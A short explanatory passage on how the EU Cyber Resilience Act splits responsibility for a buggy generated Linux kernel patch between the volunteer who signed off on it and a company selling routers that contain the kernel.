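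The exemption for volunteers does not cover companies that use their work. If a volunteer signs off on a generated kernel patch with a memory bug, the volunteer answers to the kernel's maintainers. Once the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act apply, a company that sells a router containing that kernel will have to handle the vulnerability. It may also have to compensate a customer if the bug destroys family photographs. Under the kernel's license, the company should not expect compensation from the volunteer, so it has a good reason to run its own checks before shipping the code.
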